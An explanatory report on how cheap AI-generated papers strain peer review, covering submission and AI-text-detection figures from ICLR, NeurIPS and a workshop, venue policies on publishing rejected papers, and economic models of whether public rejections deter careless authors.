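# Reputation and disclosure incentives for responsible use of AI in research

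## What is careless use of AI in research, and why does it reach reviewers?

In peer review, researchers judge one another's work before a conference or journal publishes it. Most reviewers are unpaid, and for most of the history of peer review, the labour of producing a paper limited how many they had to read. Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots and coding agents, have removed much of that labour. A coding agent can now design an experiment, run it and write up the results as a finished-looking paper with very little human attention.

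Editors and conference organisers report a growing number of papers that nobody seems to have checked before submission. One proposed remedy is to publish every submission under its authors' names after review, including rejected ones, so that careless work harms their reputations. Other remedies limit the number of submissions, ban offenders or require authors to disclose how they used AI. All of them respond to the fact that papers now take little effort to produce, while judging their quality still takes an expert's time.

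### How a paper moves through a conference

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at large annual conferences rather than in journals. The best known include the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS). Authors submit papers without their names by a fixed deadline. The organisers reject papers that break the conference's rules before any reviewer sees them, which is called desk rejection. The rest each go to several reviewers under double-blind review, in which authors and reviewers do not know each other's names. Authors reply to the reviews, and reviewers discuss the reply and may change their scores. An area chair, a senior researcher who oversees a batch of papers, then recommends a decision. ICLR expects its area chairs to weigh the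 reviews, the authors' response, the discussion and their own assessment, so scores alone do not determine the decision.

ICLR (2026) counted 19,525 valid submissions for its 2026 conference. The organisers desk-rejected 779 and authors withdrew 5,042. About 18,000 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, roughly four per paper and four per reviewer, and the conference accepted 5,355 papers (27.4% of submissions). NeurIPS received 21,575 submissions in 2025 and 30,709 in 2026 (*Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*, 2026), and accepted about a quarter of those submitted in 2026.

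Researchers often submit a rejected paper to another conference, with or without revising it. Most conferences reveal only the papers they accept, so the new reviewers cannot look up what earlier reviewers found. They may spend just as long finding problems that the first reviewers already identified.

Many conferences run this process on OpenReview, a web platform that collects the papers and reviews, hosts the discussion and controls who can see what. It stores everyone's identity but hides it during review. Afterwards, the venue can choose to make papers, reviews and names public. Double-blind review depends on that concealment. During the discussion period for ICLR 2026, a user exploited a flaw in OpenReview's programming interface to collect and release the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs for a large share of submissions. Reports of threats, harassment and attempted collusion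 followed immediately. ICLR reset all scores to what they were before the authors replied and gave every paper a new area chair.

Finding reviewers is always difficult. ICLR's organisers argue that a field of stable size will eventually have enough qualified people to review every paper, but a field with many more newcomers than experts may never have enough. Verma (2026) reports in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* that AAAI, another large AI conference, tripled its program committee to 28,000 people to handle nearly 29,000 submissions for 2026.

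Conferences therefore require qualified authors, called reciprocal reviewers, to review other submissions in return for submitting their own. ACL Rolling Review, which handles papers for the main computational linguistics conferences, asks prolific authors to review in proportion to what they submit and may desk-reject the papers of those who refuse, according to *How Many Submissions May an Author Make?* (2026). Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues explain in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) that ICML desk-rejected 497 papers in 2026, about 2% of submissions, because 398 reciprocal reviewers had broken its rules on using LLMs. But the requirement applies only to authors who qualify. About 20% of submissions to ICLR 2026 had no author on the reviewing committee, so they took up reviewers' time without supplying a reviewer.

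### Careless use and responsible use

A careless submission is a paper whose authors sent it for review without checking its claims, data or references. The clearest example is a paper that cites an article that does not exist. An LLM can invent such a reference with a believable title and author list, but an author who looked it up would discover the problem in a minute. ICLR found invented or grossly wrong references in many of its 2026 submissions and desk-rejected every paper in which the organisers confirmed them. A fake citation matters to a reviewer mostly because it suggests that people who never opened their own sources may not have checked their data carefully either.

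Responsible use of AI means that the authors check the output, can explain it and answer for it. *More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), an editorial about AI at the management journal *Organization Science*, discloses that AI was used for light copyediting and reports the editorial's own score from an AI-text detector, 8.8 out of 100. Heavier use can be responsible too. The chairs of the NeurIPS position-paper track, which takes argumentative papers, describe a responsible author as one who personally verifies every line of AI output and uses AI only to rephrase human ideas. Requiring every idea to be human is too strict for some fields. An OpenAI model, for example, disproved an old conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős with an idea of its own, which mathematicians checked.

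AI-written prose is neither sufficient nor necessary for carelessness. ICLR (2025) described possible cases of authors who submitted several slightly different versions of one paper without acknowledging the others, and noted that this does not always involve an LLM. An author can also write every sentence of a paper by hand but report results from code that an AI agent wrote and nobody read. The programmer Simon Willison defines "slop" as AI-generated content that is both unrequested and unreviewed, and the second criterion is the one that matters for research.

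Some evidence from *Organization Science* supports this. After the release of ChatGPT, the journal's editors desk-rejected 69.6% of submissions whose abstracts scored above 70% on the detector, against 43.7% of those below 15%. But when Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same author, the link between AI text and editorial decisions was no longer statistically significant. That suggests heavy AI text is more common among authors whose papers would do badly anyway, and is not itself the reason they do badly. However, the comparison includes only authors who submitted more than once, so it may lack the statistical power to detect a moderate effect.

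Careful authors who rely on AI still create a problem, because nobody else can tell that they were careful. The NeurIPS chairs concede that such authors are often indistinguishable from those who broke the track's rules. In the chairs' view, submitting AI-generated text "externalises the cost of verifying that work" and leaves reviewers to do the checking.

### Who gains and who checks

An accepted paper helps its authors get jobs, tenure, grants and computing time. Reviewers get much less for their work. Verma notes that graduate students, postdocs and junior professors do most of it, nearly always without pay. An author deciding whether to submit has no particular reason to consider how much time reviewers will spend.

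*Certification under Cheap Generation*, a theoretical paper on what journals certify, models the decision. In *Certification under Cheap Generation* (2026), a potential author submits whenever the expected value of reaching human review exceeds the cost of producing the paper. Simplified, with *p* for the chance of acceptance, *V* for what acceptance is worth and *c* for the cost of production, the author submits if

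*pV* > *c*.

In an invented example, a careless paper has a 5% chance of acceptance, and acceptance is worth 200 hours of work to its author, so the expected gain is ten hours. An author who needs a month to write the paper would not bother, but one whose agent can produce it in an afternoon has reason to submit it, and a second one too. Four reviews at three hours each take twelve hours of volunteers' time, which is more than the author expected to gain and is not included in the inequality.

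Career incentives raise *V*, and Gartenberg and colleagues looked for their effect. After a ranking based on a list of 24 journals appeared in 2005, some business schools began publishing markedly more in those journals. The researchers treated these schools as places where publication counts matter. After ChatGPT's release, AI-assisted submissions from these schools rose more than those from comparable schools that had not responded to the ranking. The measure is indirect, and the editors call it noisy.

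Submissions are growing in fields well beyond machine learning. Elsevier, the largest journal publisher, received 3.5 million in 2024 and more than 4.2 million in 2025, according to figures collected in *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026). Gault (2026) reported in October that submissions to the preprint server arXiv had doubled in two years and that its moderators were struggling to keep up. Achim also cites industry data in which researchers accepted 43% of review invitations in 2018 but only 22% in 2024. The number of invitations more than doubled over that period, so the total number of acceptances probably held roughly steady. Editors now have to ask about twice as many people for each review, while submissions keep rising.

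Achim also develops an economic model of how this could get worse. Editors cannot observe a paper's quality directly, so they screen on features that take a lot of work to produce, such as the scope of a study, which weaker researchers find hard to match. When papers take less work to produce, imitation becomes easier. To keep telling strong work from weak, editors must demand broader studies, which take longer to review, or else give up on some distinctions. More scrutiny then goes to weaker papers. Reviewers in the model volunteer because they expect to help establish something worth knowing, so they volunteer less. Past a certain point, verified knowledge stops growing and may fall, even if editors make the best possible decisions. If quality were visible, the same technology would not reduce verified knowledge or reviewers' willingness to volunteer. The damage comes from easier writing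 combined with hidden quality, and information about authors might make quality less hidden.

Fluent prose used to provide some of that information. Achim cites a study by Kusumegi and colleagues which found that more sophisticated writing was associated with a better chance of publication for human-written manuscripts, but a worse chance for those written with an LLM's help.

AI has also made reviewing easier. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found AI-generated reviews better, on every measure they could construct, than reviews by well-paid experts that editors and authors had judged unusually good. Venues that adopted such reviews could narrow the gap a good deal, but they might not close it. In *Certification under Cheap Generation*, faster checking shortens the wait only if it outpaces the extra submissions that easier writing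 brings in, and many of those are marginal rather than wrong, so a screen for errors lets them through. Much AI reviewing also currently breaks venues' rules. ICML 2026 randomly assigned some reviewers to either a ban on LLMs or a policy of limited use. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports that, in a survey afterwards, 22.5% of respondents under the ban said they had used one anyway.

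### The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop

The program chairs of the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, a small venue, have published a detailed account of these pressures. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno, in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe the field as the study of how neural networks function. The workshop meets alongside a larger conference (ICML in 2024, NeurIPS in 2025 and ICML again in 2026) and is designed to be easy to enter. Its 2025 call (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, 2025) invited papers of four or nine pages through OpenReview, welcomed work already under review at NeurIPS, and sought reviewers who had written a paper in the field.

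Submissions rose from 143 to 320 to 801 over the three editions, with only seven months between the second and the third. The venue had room for roughly 200 posters in 2026, so the chairs added a virtual tier to avoid rejecting sound papers for lack of space. They also read hundreds of abstracts themselves. They often could not tell what a paper claimed to have found, even after a third reading and in their own speciality.

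Authorship also changed. Single-author papers rose from about 9% of submissions in 2024 to 24% in 2026, when there were roughly 200 of them. On those figures, they account for more than a quarter of the growth in submissions between the first and third editions. The share of papers whose first author had another first-authored paper in the same edition rose from about 6% to 19%, and one person was first author of six. Single-author papers and papers by these repeat first authors both contained more AI-generated text than the average submission.

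To measure this, the chairs used Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector, following a method that the NeurIPS position-paper chairs had applied to their own track. Pangram splits a document into windows, by default 250 to 350 words long, and estimates the probability that each contains AI-generated text. A window is flagged if its probability is above 0.75, and a paper's score is the percentage of its windows that are flagged. A paper can therefore score 100% without AI having written every word, as long as every window contains enough AI text to be flagged. The workshop's chairs scored reviews in the same way, but a review is usually only a few windows long, so its score is coarse.

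Papers with higher scores had worse outcomes. Over 90% of the spotlight papers, the workshop's top tier, had less than a quarter of their text flagged. Scores rose through the lower tiers and were highest among the rejected and desk-rejected papers. The desk-rejected papers would have scored high in any case, because the detector helped pick the candidates for desk rejection. Before review, the chairs screened for abstracts that Pangram scored as heavily AI-generated and, separately, for fabricated references. One chair read each flagged paper, and they desk-rejected 59 of the 801, only for incomprehensible abstracts or egregious fabrication. The pattern among papers that went to reviewers is better evidence, though reviewers who recognise AI prose may mark papers down for their style as well as their substance.

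Reviewers had taken up AI as well. In 2024, the detector classified nearly every review as human-written. By 2026, it flagged at least one passage in half of the reviews and the entire text in 17%. On heavily AI-generated papers, AI-generated reviews gave a mean recommendation of 3.82, compared with 3.08 for human-written ones. The chairs then compared reviews of the same paper, using the 24 heavily AI-generated papers that had at least one review of each kind. The AI-generated reviews averaged 1.38 points higher and were also higher on all four component ratings. The sample is small, though, and the comparison doesn't control for differences between reviewers. Those who used AI to write their reviews might have been lenient without it.

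Data from ICLR 2026 suggest a similar pattern on a much larger scale. Pangram, which sells the detector and so has an interest in the result, classed 15,899 reviews (21%) as fully AI-generated and found that 9% of papers were more than half AI text. Papers with more AI text received lower scores, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025), but fully AI-generated reviews gave an average score of 4.4, compared with about 4.1 for fully human ones. If AI-generated reviews really are more lenient, AI raises *p* for a careless paper as well as lowering *c*, at least when the reviewer is not reading closely either.

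A detector of this kind measures style, so it cannot show whether an agent ran the experiments, whether the authors checked the output, or whether the findings are wrong. Across hundreds of papers, it can show how common AI-written prose has become and how that prose correlates with editorial decisions, even if it misjudges some individual texts. The workshop's figures also do not show how much of the growth AI caused, since the field was expanding quickly anyway and the chairs did not try to separate the two. *Organization Science* has firmer evidence on this question. Its submissions rose by 42% after ChatGPT appeared, while the number with little or no AI text in the abstract fell, so AI-assisted papers account for the whole increase.

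The chairs asked authors for permission to print some of the most heavily AI-generated abstracts as examples, and nearly all refused. They had been willing to have reviewers spend time on the work while their names were hidden, but did not want the public to see it. This fits the chairs' suggestion that authors would take more care if every submission were eventually made public under their names. But few people would agree to have their abstract printed as an example of AI writing, however carefully they had checked it.

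## What would be made public, and which venues already do it?

The chairs of the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop had to ask permission to print those abstracts because most venues make public only the papers they accept. They suggest that venues keep double-blind review but, once it is over, publish every submission, including the rejected ones, with its authors' names and reviews. They also raise the possibility of publishing the results of automated checks, such as a paper's AI-text score or a flag for references that may not exist.

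The chairs argue that such a record would make authors more careful with each paper and, over time, give researchers who repeatedly submit large volumes of poor work a public reputation for it. That requires a way to connect one person's submissions, which OpenReview already provides. ICLR requires every author to have an OpenReview profile, and clicking an author's name in a submission opens that profile.

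Venues such as ICML already apply the principle behind the proposal by holding authors fully responsible for everything in their papers, including text from AI tools. But when ICML rejects a careless paper, the reviewers who found the errors normally don't learn who made them.

### The separate choices

A venue can publish a paper and its reviews without naming the authors. Readers then learn what experts thought was wrong with the work, but nobody's reputation changes. Adding names lets the record affect reputations, but it also limits who can use the record. NeurIPS tells reviewers not to look for earlier reviews of a resubmitted paper, because they might discover who wrote it. A named record from one conference is therefore little help to double-blind reviewers at the next. Its readers are more likely to be employers, funders and possible co-authors.

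Which version of the paper people can see also matters. ICLR authors may revise their papers during the public discussion, so a careless author could wait for reviewers to find the mistakes and then correct them. A record with only the final version would hide this. ICLR keeps links to the versions authors submitted, and in 2026 ICML began publishing the original submission of each accepted paper alongside the final one.

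A venue can publish authors' names at the start, which ends double-blind review, or after the decision, which preserves it. It then has to decide which outcomes to cover, whether authors may refuse, and whether they can remove the record later. These decisions determine how easily a careless author can avoid a public record. If withdrawing a paper also erased its record, authors could wait for the reviews and withdraw if they were bad. This would be a large gap, since about a quarter of submissions to ICLR 2026 were withdrawn.

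### Venues that publish what they review

ICLR comes closest to the proposal, and the workshop's chairs cite its 2026 author guide as a precedent. The 2027 rules are the same in this respect. ICLR scheduled the public release of reviews, without reviewers' names, for October 29, 2026, and of decisions for December 9. After that it names every paper's authors, whether the paper was accepted, rejected or withdrawn. If authors withdraw after the submission deadline, ICLR names them immediately instead. Nobody can delete a paper after that deadline. Authors may still submit rejected papers elsewhere, with or without changes.

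The chairs of ICLR 2027 defend the rule as fair to reviewers. They argue that authors who ask someone to spend time on their paper "should be willing to publicly associate themselves with that paper" whatever the outcome. This argument does not depend on whether publicity deters anyone. The defence is new, although the rule dates from the start of ICLR's experiment with open review. The chairs consider the rule especially valuable now that AI can produce papers so easily. One could object that standing behind a paper is different from accepting a permanent public rejection. An author may be honest about a first attempt, have checked all of it, and still prefer to keep the reviews private.

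*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a journal that takes submissions all year, makes submitted papers public but lets authors stay anonymous. Under TMLR's *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies*, a submission becomes public when an action editor, the journal's equivalent of an area chair, assigns reviewers to it. The reviews become public once all of them are in. Rejected and withdrawn papers stay online, and their authors choose whether to reveal their names. Authors who reveal their names after a rejection may not submit a revised version to TMLR, presumably because new reviewers could find out who they are. Authors who hope to revise and resubmit therefore have a reason to stay anonymous.

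TMLR's stated reasons for openness are transparency, better and more constructive reviews, and easier communication between authors and reviewers. It hides identities because evidence suggests that reviewers who know the authors' names may be biased. None of these reasons concerns deterring careless authors, and a record without names would do little to deter them.

The ACM Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is giving up author anonymity for 2027 and posting every submission publicly. Authors must consent to this when they submit. The 99-member program committee voted for these policies after long debate, explicitly in response to generative AI, and describes them as experiments.

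STOC says it names authors because they should be willing to stand behind their work, and because names make it easier for the committee to find reviewers and avoid conflicts of interest. It says it posts the papers because authors should submit finished work, not drafts rushed to meet the deadline. Reviewers can also use LLMs on a public paper without breaching confidentiality, whereas NeurIPS forbids its reviewers to share submissions with any LLM it has not approved. STOC's policies do not mention publishing the reviews. If the reviews stay private, an outsider could identify the rejected papers by comparing the submissions with the conference program, but could not see why STOC rejected them.

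Some journals in other fields adopted public review well before AI-written papers became a concern. eLife, a journal for the life sciences and medicine, announced that from January 31, 2023, it would publish every paper it reviewed (infoDOCKET, *eLife ends accept/reject decisions following peer review*, 2022). Each paper now appears with its reviews and a short assessment of how significant the findings are and how good the evidence is. Authors agree to this when they enter review. They can ask eLife to correct factual errors in the reviews, but they cannot stop publication over a disagreement with the reviewers.

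Michael Eisen, then the editor-in-chief, said that eLife was giving up the role of gatekeeper, returning control over publishing to authors and recovering what is lost when reviews are reduced to a yes or no. The short assessment could also affect reputations, since a hiring committee is more likely to read a few sentences about the evidence than a set of full reviews. eLife's *Scientific Publishing* reports that the journal lost its impact factor because of the change. Many institutions use this citation score to judge where researchers publish.

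Copernicus Publications, which publishes the journals of the European Geosciences Union, has reviewed papers in public since 2001. According to its *Interactive Public Peer Review*, editors give a manuscript a quick initial check and post it as a preprint under its authors' names. Referees then comment publicly, by name or anonymously, other scientists may add signed comments, and the authors reply. This is meant to encourage scientific discussion and make quality control more effective and transparent.

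According to Earth System Science Data's *Process of peer review and publication*, rejected manuscripts and their reviews stay in the forum, and authors cannot withdraw them. History of Geo- and Space Sciences' *Frequently asked questions (FAQs)* lets authors formally withdraw a preprint after rejection, but this only adds a notice to the preprint, which stays online. Copernicus Publications' *Publication policy* keeps even fraudulent papers online, with a note explaining the malpractice. History of Geo- and Space Sciences says it regrets that permanent archiving may disadvantage some authors in exceptional cases, but considers the benefits greater.

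### Venues that let authors decide

NeurIPS publishes the reviews and discussion of accepted papers. When a paper is rejected, its authors have two weeks after the decision to opt in to publication under their names. If they do, OpenReview marks the paper as rejected. ICML introduced public reviews in 2025 and likewise keeps rejected papers private unless their authors opt in. An opt-in record can do little to deter carelessness, because authors who did not check their paper can decline.

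Both conferences use reputation more narrowly and mostly in private. ICML keeps a list of people it finds to have violated its ethics standards, and may give it to conferences, journals or other organisations that request it. NeurIPS may tell its sister conferences and the authors' institutions about plagiarism or collusion, after giving the accused a chance to respond. These measures require a finding of misconduct. A paper that was merely careless would usually be rejected, and no other venue would hear about it.

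The Alignment Journal, a new journal for research on giving AI systems human values, tentatively plans to keep review discussions confidential but let authors publish the discussion if their paper is rejected, for example because they think the review was unfair. This option is meant to hold reviewers accountable, not authors. The founders believe that confidentiality makes discussion more honest and protects reviewers, especially junior ones, from retaliation, but they admit that it also protects lazy reviewers.

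Readers may easily work out that a paper was rejected even if the journal doesn't announce it. *The Alignment Journal organization personnel and scope* says the journal will list manuscripts under review on its homepage, where researchers can volunteer to review them, and that each submission normally needs a public preprint that names its authors. If a listed paper never appears in the journal, anyone keeping track can infer that the journal rejected it or the authors withdrew it. The founders know this and do not intend to draw attention to it.

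The table compares what each venue does with papers it turns down.

| Venue | Rejected paper public? | Authors named? | Reviews public? | Can authors refuse or remove it? | Papers turned away before review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2027 | Yes | Yes, after the decision | Yes | No | Not specified |
| TMLR | Yes | Only if authors choose | Yes | They can withhold their names only | Never public |
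| STOC 2027 | Yes | Yes, from the start | Not specified | No, consent is a condition of submission | Public, like all submissions |
| eLife | No rejection after review | Yes, from the preprint | Yes | Not once review has begun | No eLife record |
| Copernicus Publications | Yes | Yes, from the start | Yes | No, withdrawal only adds a notice | Not posted |
| NeurIPS 2026 | Only if authors opt in | Yes, if they opt in | Only if authors opt in | Yes | Not specified |
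| ICML 2026 | Only if authors opt in | Not specified | Only if authors opt in | Yes | Not specified |
| Alignment Journal (planned) | Yes, as a preprint | Yes, on the preprint | Only if authors choose | Yes, for the reviews | Not listed on the homepage |

None of these rules provides for the proposal's last element, publishing AI-text scores or flags for invented references. ICLR 2027 requires an AI-use statement in every paper, which becomes public with the rest of the submission, but authors write that statement themselves.

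### Papers rejected before review

Most of the venues that publish rejected papers leave out those that fail an initial screen. TMLR makes all submissions public except desk-rejected papers, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Copernicus posts only manuscripts that pass the initial check, and eLife publishes only the preprints its editors choose to review. ICLR's rule covers accepted, rejected and withdrawn papers without specifying whether "rejected" includes desk rejections. The workshop chairs' proposal is also unclear on this point, because it would publish all submissions once review is over, and desk-rejected papers never enter review.

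Exempting desk-rejected papers from the public record would hide the worst cases. The people who submitted the 59 papers that the workshop desk-rejected for incoherence or fabrication would keep their names out of the record, while someone whose careful paper narrowly missed acceptance would have a public rejection. As a venue got better at catching careless work early, the public would see less of it.

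There are good reasons, however, not to publish every desk rejection, since many have nothing to do with carelessness. TMLR may turn a paper away because it is out of scope or because the journal lacks reviewers with the right expertise. ICLR rejects papers that exceed the page limit and, for 2027, rejects randomly chosen papers when an author exceeds the submission limit. When ICML desk-rejected papers over LLM use, it punished authors for what a reviewer did, regardless of the paper's quality. A reader who saw only "desk-rejected" beside an author's name could not tell whether the paper contained an invented reference or was a page too long.

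A venue could instead publish desk rejections only for confirmed fabrication, state the reason, and let the authors reply before publication. ICLR's organisers already confirm that references are invented before they desk-reject a paper for them, so they would have most of the information needed to do this.

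## How could publicity change an author's decision to submit?

When rejections stay private, an author only weighs the expected value of acceptance against the effort of preparing the paper. If the venue publishes rejected papers by name, the author also has to consider how likely it is that anyone important will notice a rejection, and how much harm that would do.

### A model of the decision

A simple model illustrates the change. Let *p* be the chance of acceptance, *B* its benefit to the author (*V* in the earlier inequality) and *c* the cost of preparing the paper. Let *a* be the chance that someone who matters to the author, such as an employer or a possible co-author, sees the rejection, and *R* the author's loss if they do. The author submits if

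*pB* − *c* − (1 − *p*)*aR* > 0.

The last term is the expected loss from a public rejection. The numbers below are illustrative, though some real measurements exist from other fields that publish poor results by name. *B* is 100 and *a* is 0.2 throughout.

A careless author without an established reputation might want one publication for a job application and not plan to stay in research. Suppose the paper has a 5% chance of acceptance, preparing it reduces the author's gain by 1, and a rejection would reduce it by only 5 if the wrong person saw it. The author's expected gain is 5 − 1 − 0.95 = 3.05 if rejections are public and 4 if they are private, so the author submits either way.

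A careless author with a reputation to lose has the same chance of acceptance and the same costs, but an *R* of 80. The expected cost of rejection rises to 15.2 and the total falls to −11.2, so the author doesn't submit, which is the result supporters of publicity want.

A careful doctoral student might have a paper that costs 20 to prepare and has a 30% chance of acceptance. If rejections stay private, the student expects to gain 10 by submitting. With publicity and an *R* of 80, the expected gain falls to −1.2, so the student doesn't submit either, even though the paper is six times as likely to be accepted as the careless one. A rejection does less harm if readers can tell that the student was careful. With an *R* of 20, the expected gain is 7.2, and the student submits.

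Whether publicity helps therefore depends mostly on who has a reputation to lose and on whether readers can tell careful rejections from careless ones. The careless authors stop submitting once *aR* exceeds about 4.2, and the student stops only above about 14.3, so an equal penalty for everyone between those figures would deter only the careless authors, even if readers couldn't tell the rejections apart. But the penalty differs between authors, and venues can't set it, because *R* depends on how employers and colleagues react. Stopping the careless author with an *R* of 5 would require an *a* of about 0.84, which would stop the student even with an *R* of 20.

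The model also shows why careless authors submit so many papers. A careless author can prepare twenty papers with the effort the student puts into one, and without publicity the expected gain from those twenty is 80 instead of 10.

Authors could respond to publicity by checking their papers instead of withholding them, as the chairs of the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop hope. Raising the chance of acceptance by one percentage point is worth 1 to an author when rejections are private, and 1.16 when they are public and *R* is 80, because it also makes a harmful rejection less likely. This extra incentive is fairly small. Most of the reward for checking comes from readers being able to recognise careful work, which gains the student 8.4 if *R* falls from 80 to 20 as a result.

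Poor reviewing counteracts the deterrent effect of publicity. In *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is*, Jessica Hullman (2026) points out that noisier reviews make submitting sloppy papers more attractive, because the author might get lucky. If noise raised a careless paper's chance of acceptance from 5% to 10%, the author with no reputation to lose would expect to gain 8.1 under full publicity, about twice the expected gain under private but more accurate review.

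Reputation is also only part of *R*. *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (Rao, Payan et al., 2025) surveyed 2,385 people involved in machine learning conferences. Among authors, 28.4% said they sometimes avoid venues that publish rejected submissions and their reviews. More than half of those who explained why mentioned resubmission bias, the tendency of reviewers to judge a paper more harshly if they know that another venue rejected it. This bias matters even to an author with no reputation to lose. A careless paper with a 5% chance at each venue has about a 23% chance of getting into at least one of five if each set of reviewers judges it independently, but a public record of its rejections lowers that chance.

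The survey suggests that both effects in the model are real, though it can't show how large they are. Some authors said they hold back papers they consider unfinished, while others worried about their reputations, especially early in their careers. Rao and colleagues recruited respondents through ICLR 2025, which publishes its rejections, so the survey probably missed many people who always avoid venues that do this. Of the 648 respondents who answered a question about AI slop, 71.9% thought that publishing rejected papers with their authors' names could deter it. Asked which mattered more, 45% preferred to deter very poor submissions even if some legitimate ones were lost, and 38% preferred the reverse.

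### What a rejection tells readers

How much a rejection should hurt an author's reputation depends on what readers can learn from it. Suppose that half of all submissions are careless, and that careless papers have a 5% chance of acceptance and careful papers 30%, as in the model. Careless papers then make up 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.70), or about 58%, of the rejections. A reader who knows only that a venue rejected a paper should therefore raise their estimate that its author was careless from 50% to about 58%, which hardly justifies a large loss of reputation.

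A long record is much more informative than a single decision. If each decision is independent, a careless author is about 21 times as likely as a careful one to receive ten rejections in a row. This supports the workshop chairs' claim that publicity would eventually expose people who repeatedly submit poor work. But a newcomer's record may contain only one paper, and readers who already trust an author have less reason to change their minds. If a reader is 90% confident that a well-known researcher is careful, one rejection should lower that confidence to 87%. If the reader is 50% confident in a newcomer, one rejection should lower it to 42%.

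The reason for a rejection also matters. Fourie (2026), in *The Value of Peer Review and the Reward to Reputation*, models a journal whose experts can read only some of its submissions. The journal can reject the rest unread, or check them with a faster, less accurate tool of the kind AI now provides. Readers see only which papers the journal approved. A paper rejected because the journal ran out of reviewers hasn't failed any test, so the rejection shouldn't count against it. In Fourie's example, experts reach a quarter of the papers, and the tool passes three-quarters of the good papers and a fifth of the bad ones. If half of all submissions are good, an unapproved paper has a 43% chance of being good when the journal rejects what its experts can't read. If the tool checks those papers instead, the chance is 18%.

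As venues screen more papers with AI, a rejection becomes stronger evidence that something is wrong, so a public rejection does more harm to careful authors whose papers the tool fails by mistake. Publishing the reviews would help, because readers could then see whether an expert had read the paper and what the expert found.

Venues have their own reasons to keep rejections private. In *Fear of Rejection?*, Farhi, Lerner and Tirole (2013) studied businesses that certify product quality. These certifiers may hide failed applications because sellers want to avoid the stigma, and because secrecy makes a lower-tier certificate look worse, which increases a top certifier's market power. Similarly, when rejections are private, readers may suspect that any paper in a modest journal was first rejected by a better one. Public records would clear authors who had never tried a better journal. But Farhi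 and colleagues also conclude that transparency doesn't help to screen sellers who differ from one another. If that carries over to research, publishing rejections won't by itself separate careful authors from careless ones.

### Authors who can start again

The case of the author with an *R* of 5 closely resembles a problem in the economics of the internet. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) asked what happens to cooperation when people can discard a bad reputation by registering under a new name.

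In their model, players meet in random pairs and each decides whether to cooperate. Each gains 1 if both cooperate and nothing if neither does. A player who cheats a cooperative partner gains 2, and the partner loses 1. Everyone can look up what each name has done before. When names are permanent, players can sustain nearly full cooperation by punishing anyone who cheated in the previous round. But if players can change names freely, a cheat can return as a newcomer in the next round and avoid punishment.

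The solution is to put newcomers at a disadvantage. They cooperate with established players, who sometimes cheat them in return. These "dues" only have to be high enough that a player would rather keep an old name and behave well than cheat and start again under a new one. Most newcomers have done nothing wrong, but they bear the dues too. Distrusting newcomers only after somebody has cheated would rarely spare them, because players occasionally make mistakes, and in a large community someone makes one almost every round.

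Friedman and Resnick prove that no other equilibrium does significantly better. If a fraction *α* of players leaves and is replaced each round, the best average payoff in a large community with few mistakes is 1 − *α*/(2 − *α*), where 1 represents full cooperation. This payoff is about 0.95 when a tenth of the players leave each round. The loss is small, but it comes from how established players treat newcomers.

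Researchers can't change names so easily. An accepted paper helps its author only if it carries the author's real name, and an established researcher who took a new name would lose credit for all earlier publications. The model better fits people who aren't established in the field. Somebody with no publications loses little by leaving after a bad rejection, and a reader can't tell that person from a doctoral student submitting a first paper. If readers respond by distrusting all unknown names, the student is harmed by other people's carelessness.

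ICLR's figures show how difficult this is to avoid. In 2026, papers that went to full review with no author on the reviewing committee were accepted at about half the rate of other papers, but ICLR reports that many of them were excellent. The reviewers didn't know the authors' names, so prejudice against unknown people is unlikely to explain much of the gap. A reader who distrusted the whole group would misjudge many of these papers, even though they were weaker on average.

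Friedman and Resnick consider two ways to spare newcomers. The first is to charge for each new name, but a fee high enough to discourage rich players from cheating may keep poor ones out. A submission fee could do the same if companies can easily pay it but students can't afford it. The second is to give each person a single permanent pseudonym per community. An intermediary checks that nobody receives two, and encryption prevents it from learning which pseudonym belongs to whom.

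A conference could use such pseudonyms to recognise repeat offenders without naming them publicly. However, once authors claimed an accepted paper under their own names, anyone could link them to every rejection under the same pseudonym. Hiding the pseudonym on accepted papers would prevent this, but the pseudonym's public record would then contain only rejections.

### Careful authors who avoid useful work

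In the model, a careful author chooses only whether to submit a paper. Publicity could also change what careful authors work on, by making them avoid useful work that might look bad. Ely and Välimäki (2003), in *Bad Reputation*, describe an extreme case in which concern for reputation destroys all the value of a relationship. Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2008), in *When is Reputation Bad?*, explain the example and work out when the result holds.

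In the example, each car brought to a mechanic needs either a new engine or a tune-up, with equal probability, and only the mechanic can tell which. Customers come one at a time. They know which repairs the mechanic made in the past, but not whether those cars needed them. They also think there is a small chance that the mechanic is a crook who replaces every engine. An honest mechanic replaces only half of them, so each replacement doubles the odds that the mechanic is a crook, while a single tune-up shows that the mechanic is not.

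Suppose that the odds that a mechanic is a crook start at 1 to 99, that a correct repair is worth 1 to the customer, and that a wrong one costs 2. Even if an honest mechanic always makes the correct repair, customers will stay away once those odds exceed 2 to 1. The odds get that high after eight engine replacements in a row, starting with the first customer.

Suppose an honest mechanic has made seven replacements, and an eighth would end the business even if the car needs it. A tune-up would prove that the mechanic isn't a crook, so a mechanic who cares enough about future business will do one even when the car needs a replacement. Customers can work this out, so they stay away after seven replacements. But then the seventh replacement ends the business, and the mechanic has the same temptation after six. The same reasoning applies all the way back to the first customer, so a patient, honest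 mechanic ends up with almost no business. Customers would have come if they couldn't see past repairs.

A researcher could be in a milder version of this position. Ambitious ideas, replications that contradict a well-known result, and first papers in an unfamiliar field may be rejected more often, however carefully the authors worked. If employers see those rejections and can choose someone else, a careful researcher may submit safer and less useful papers.

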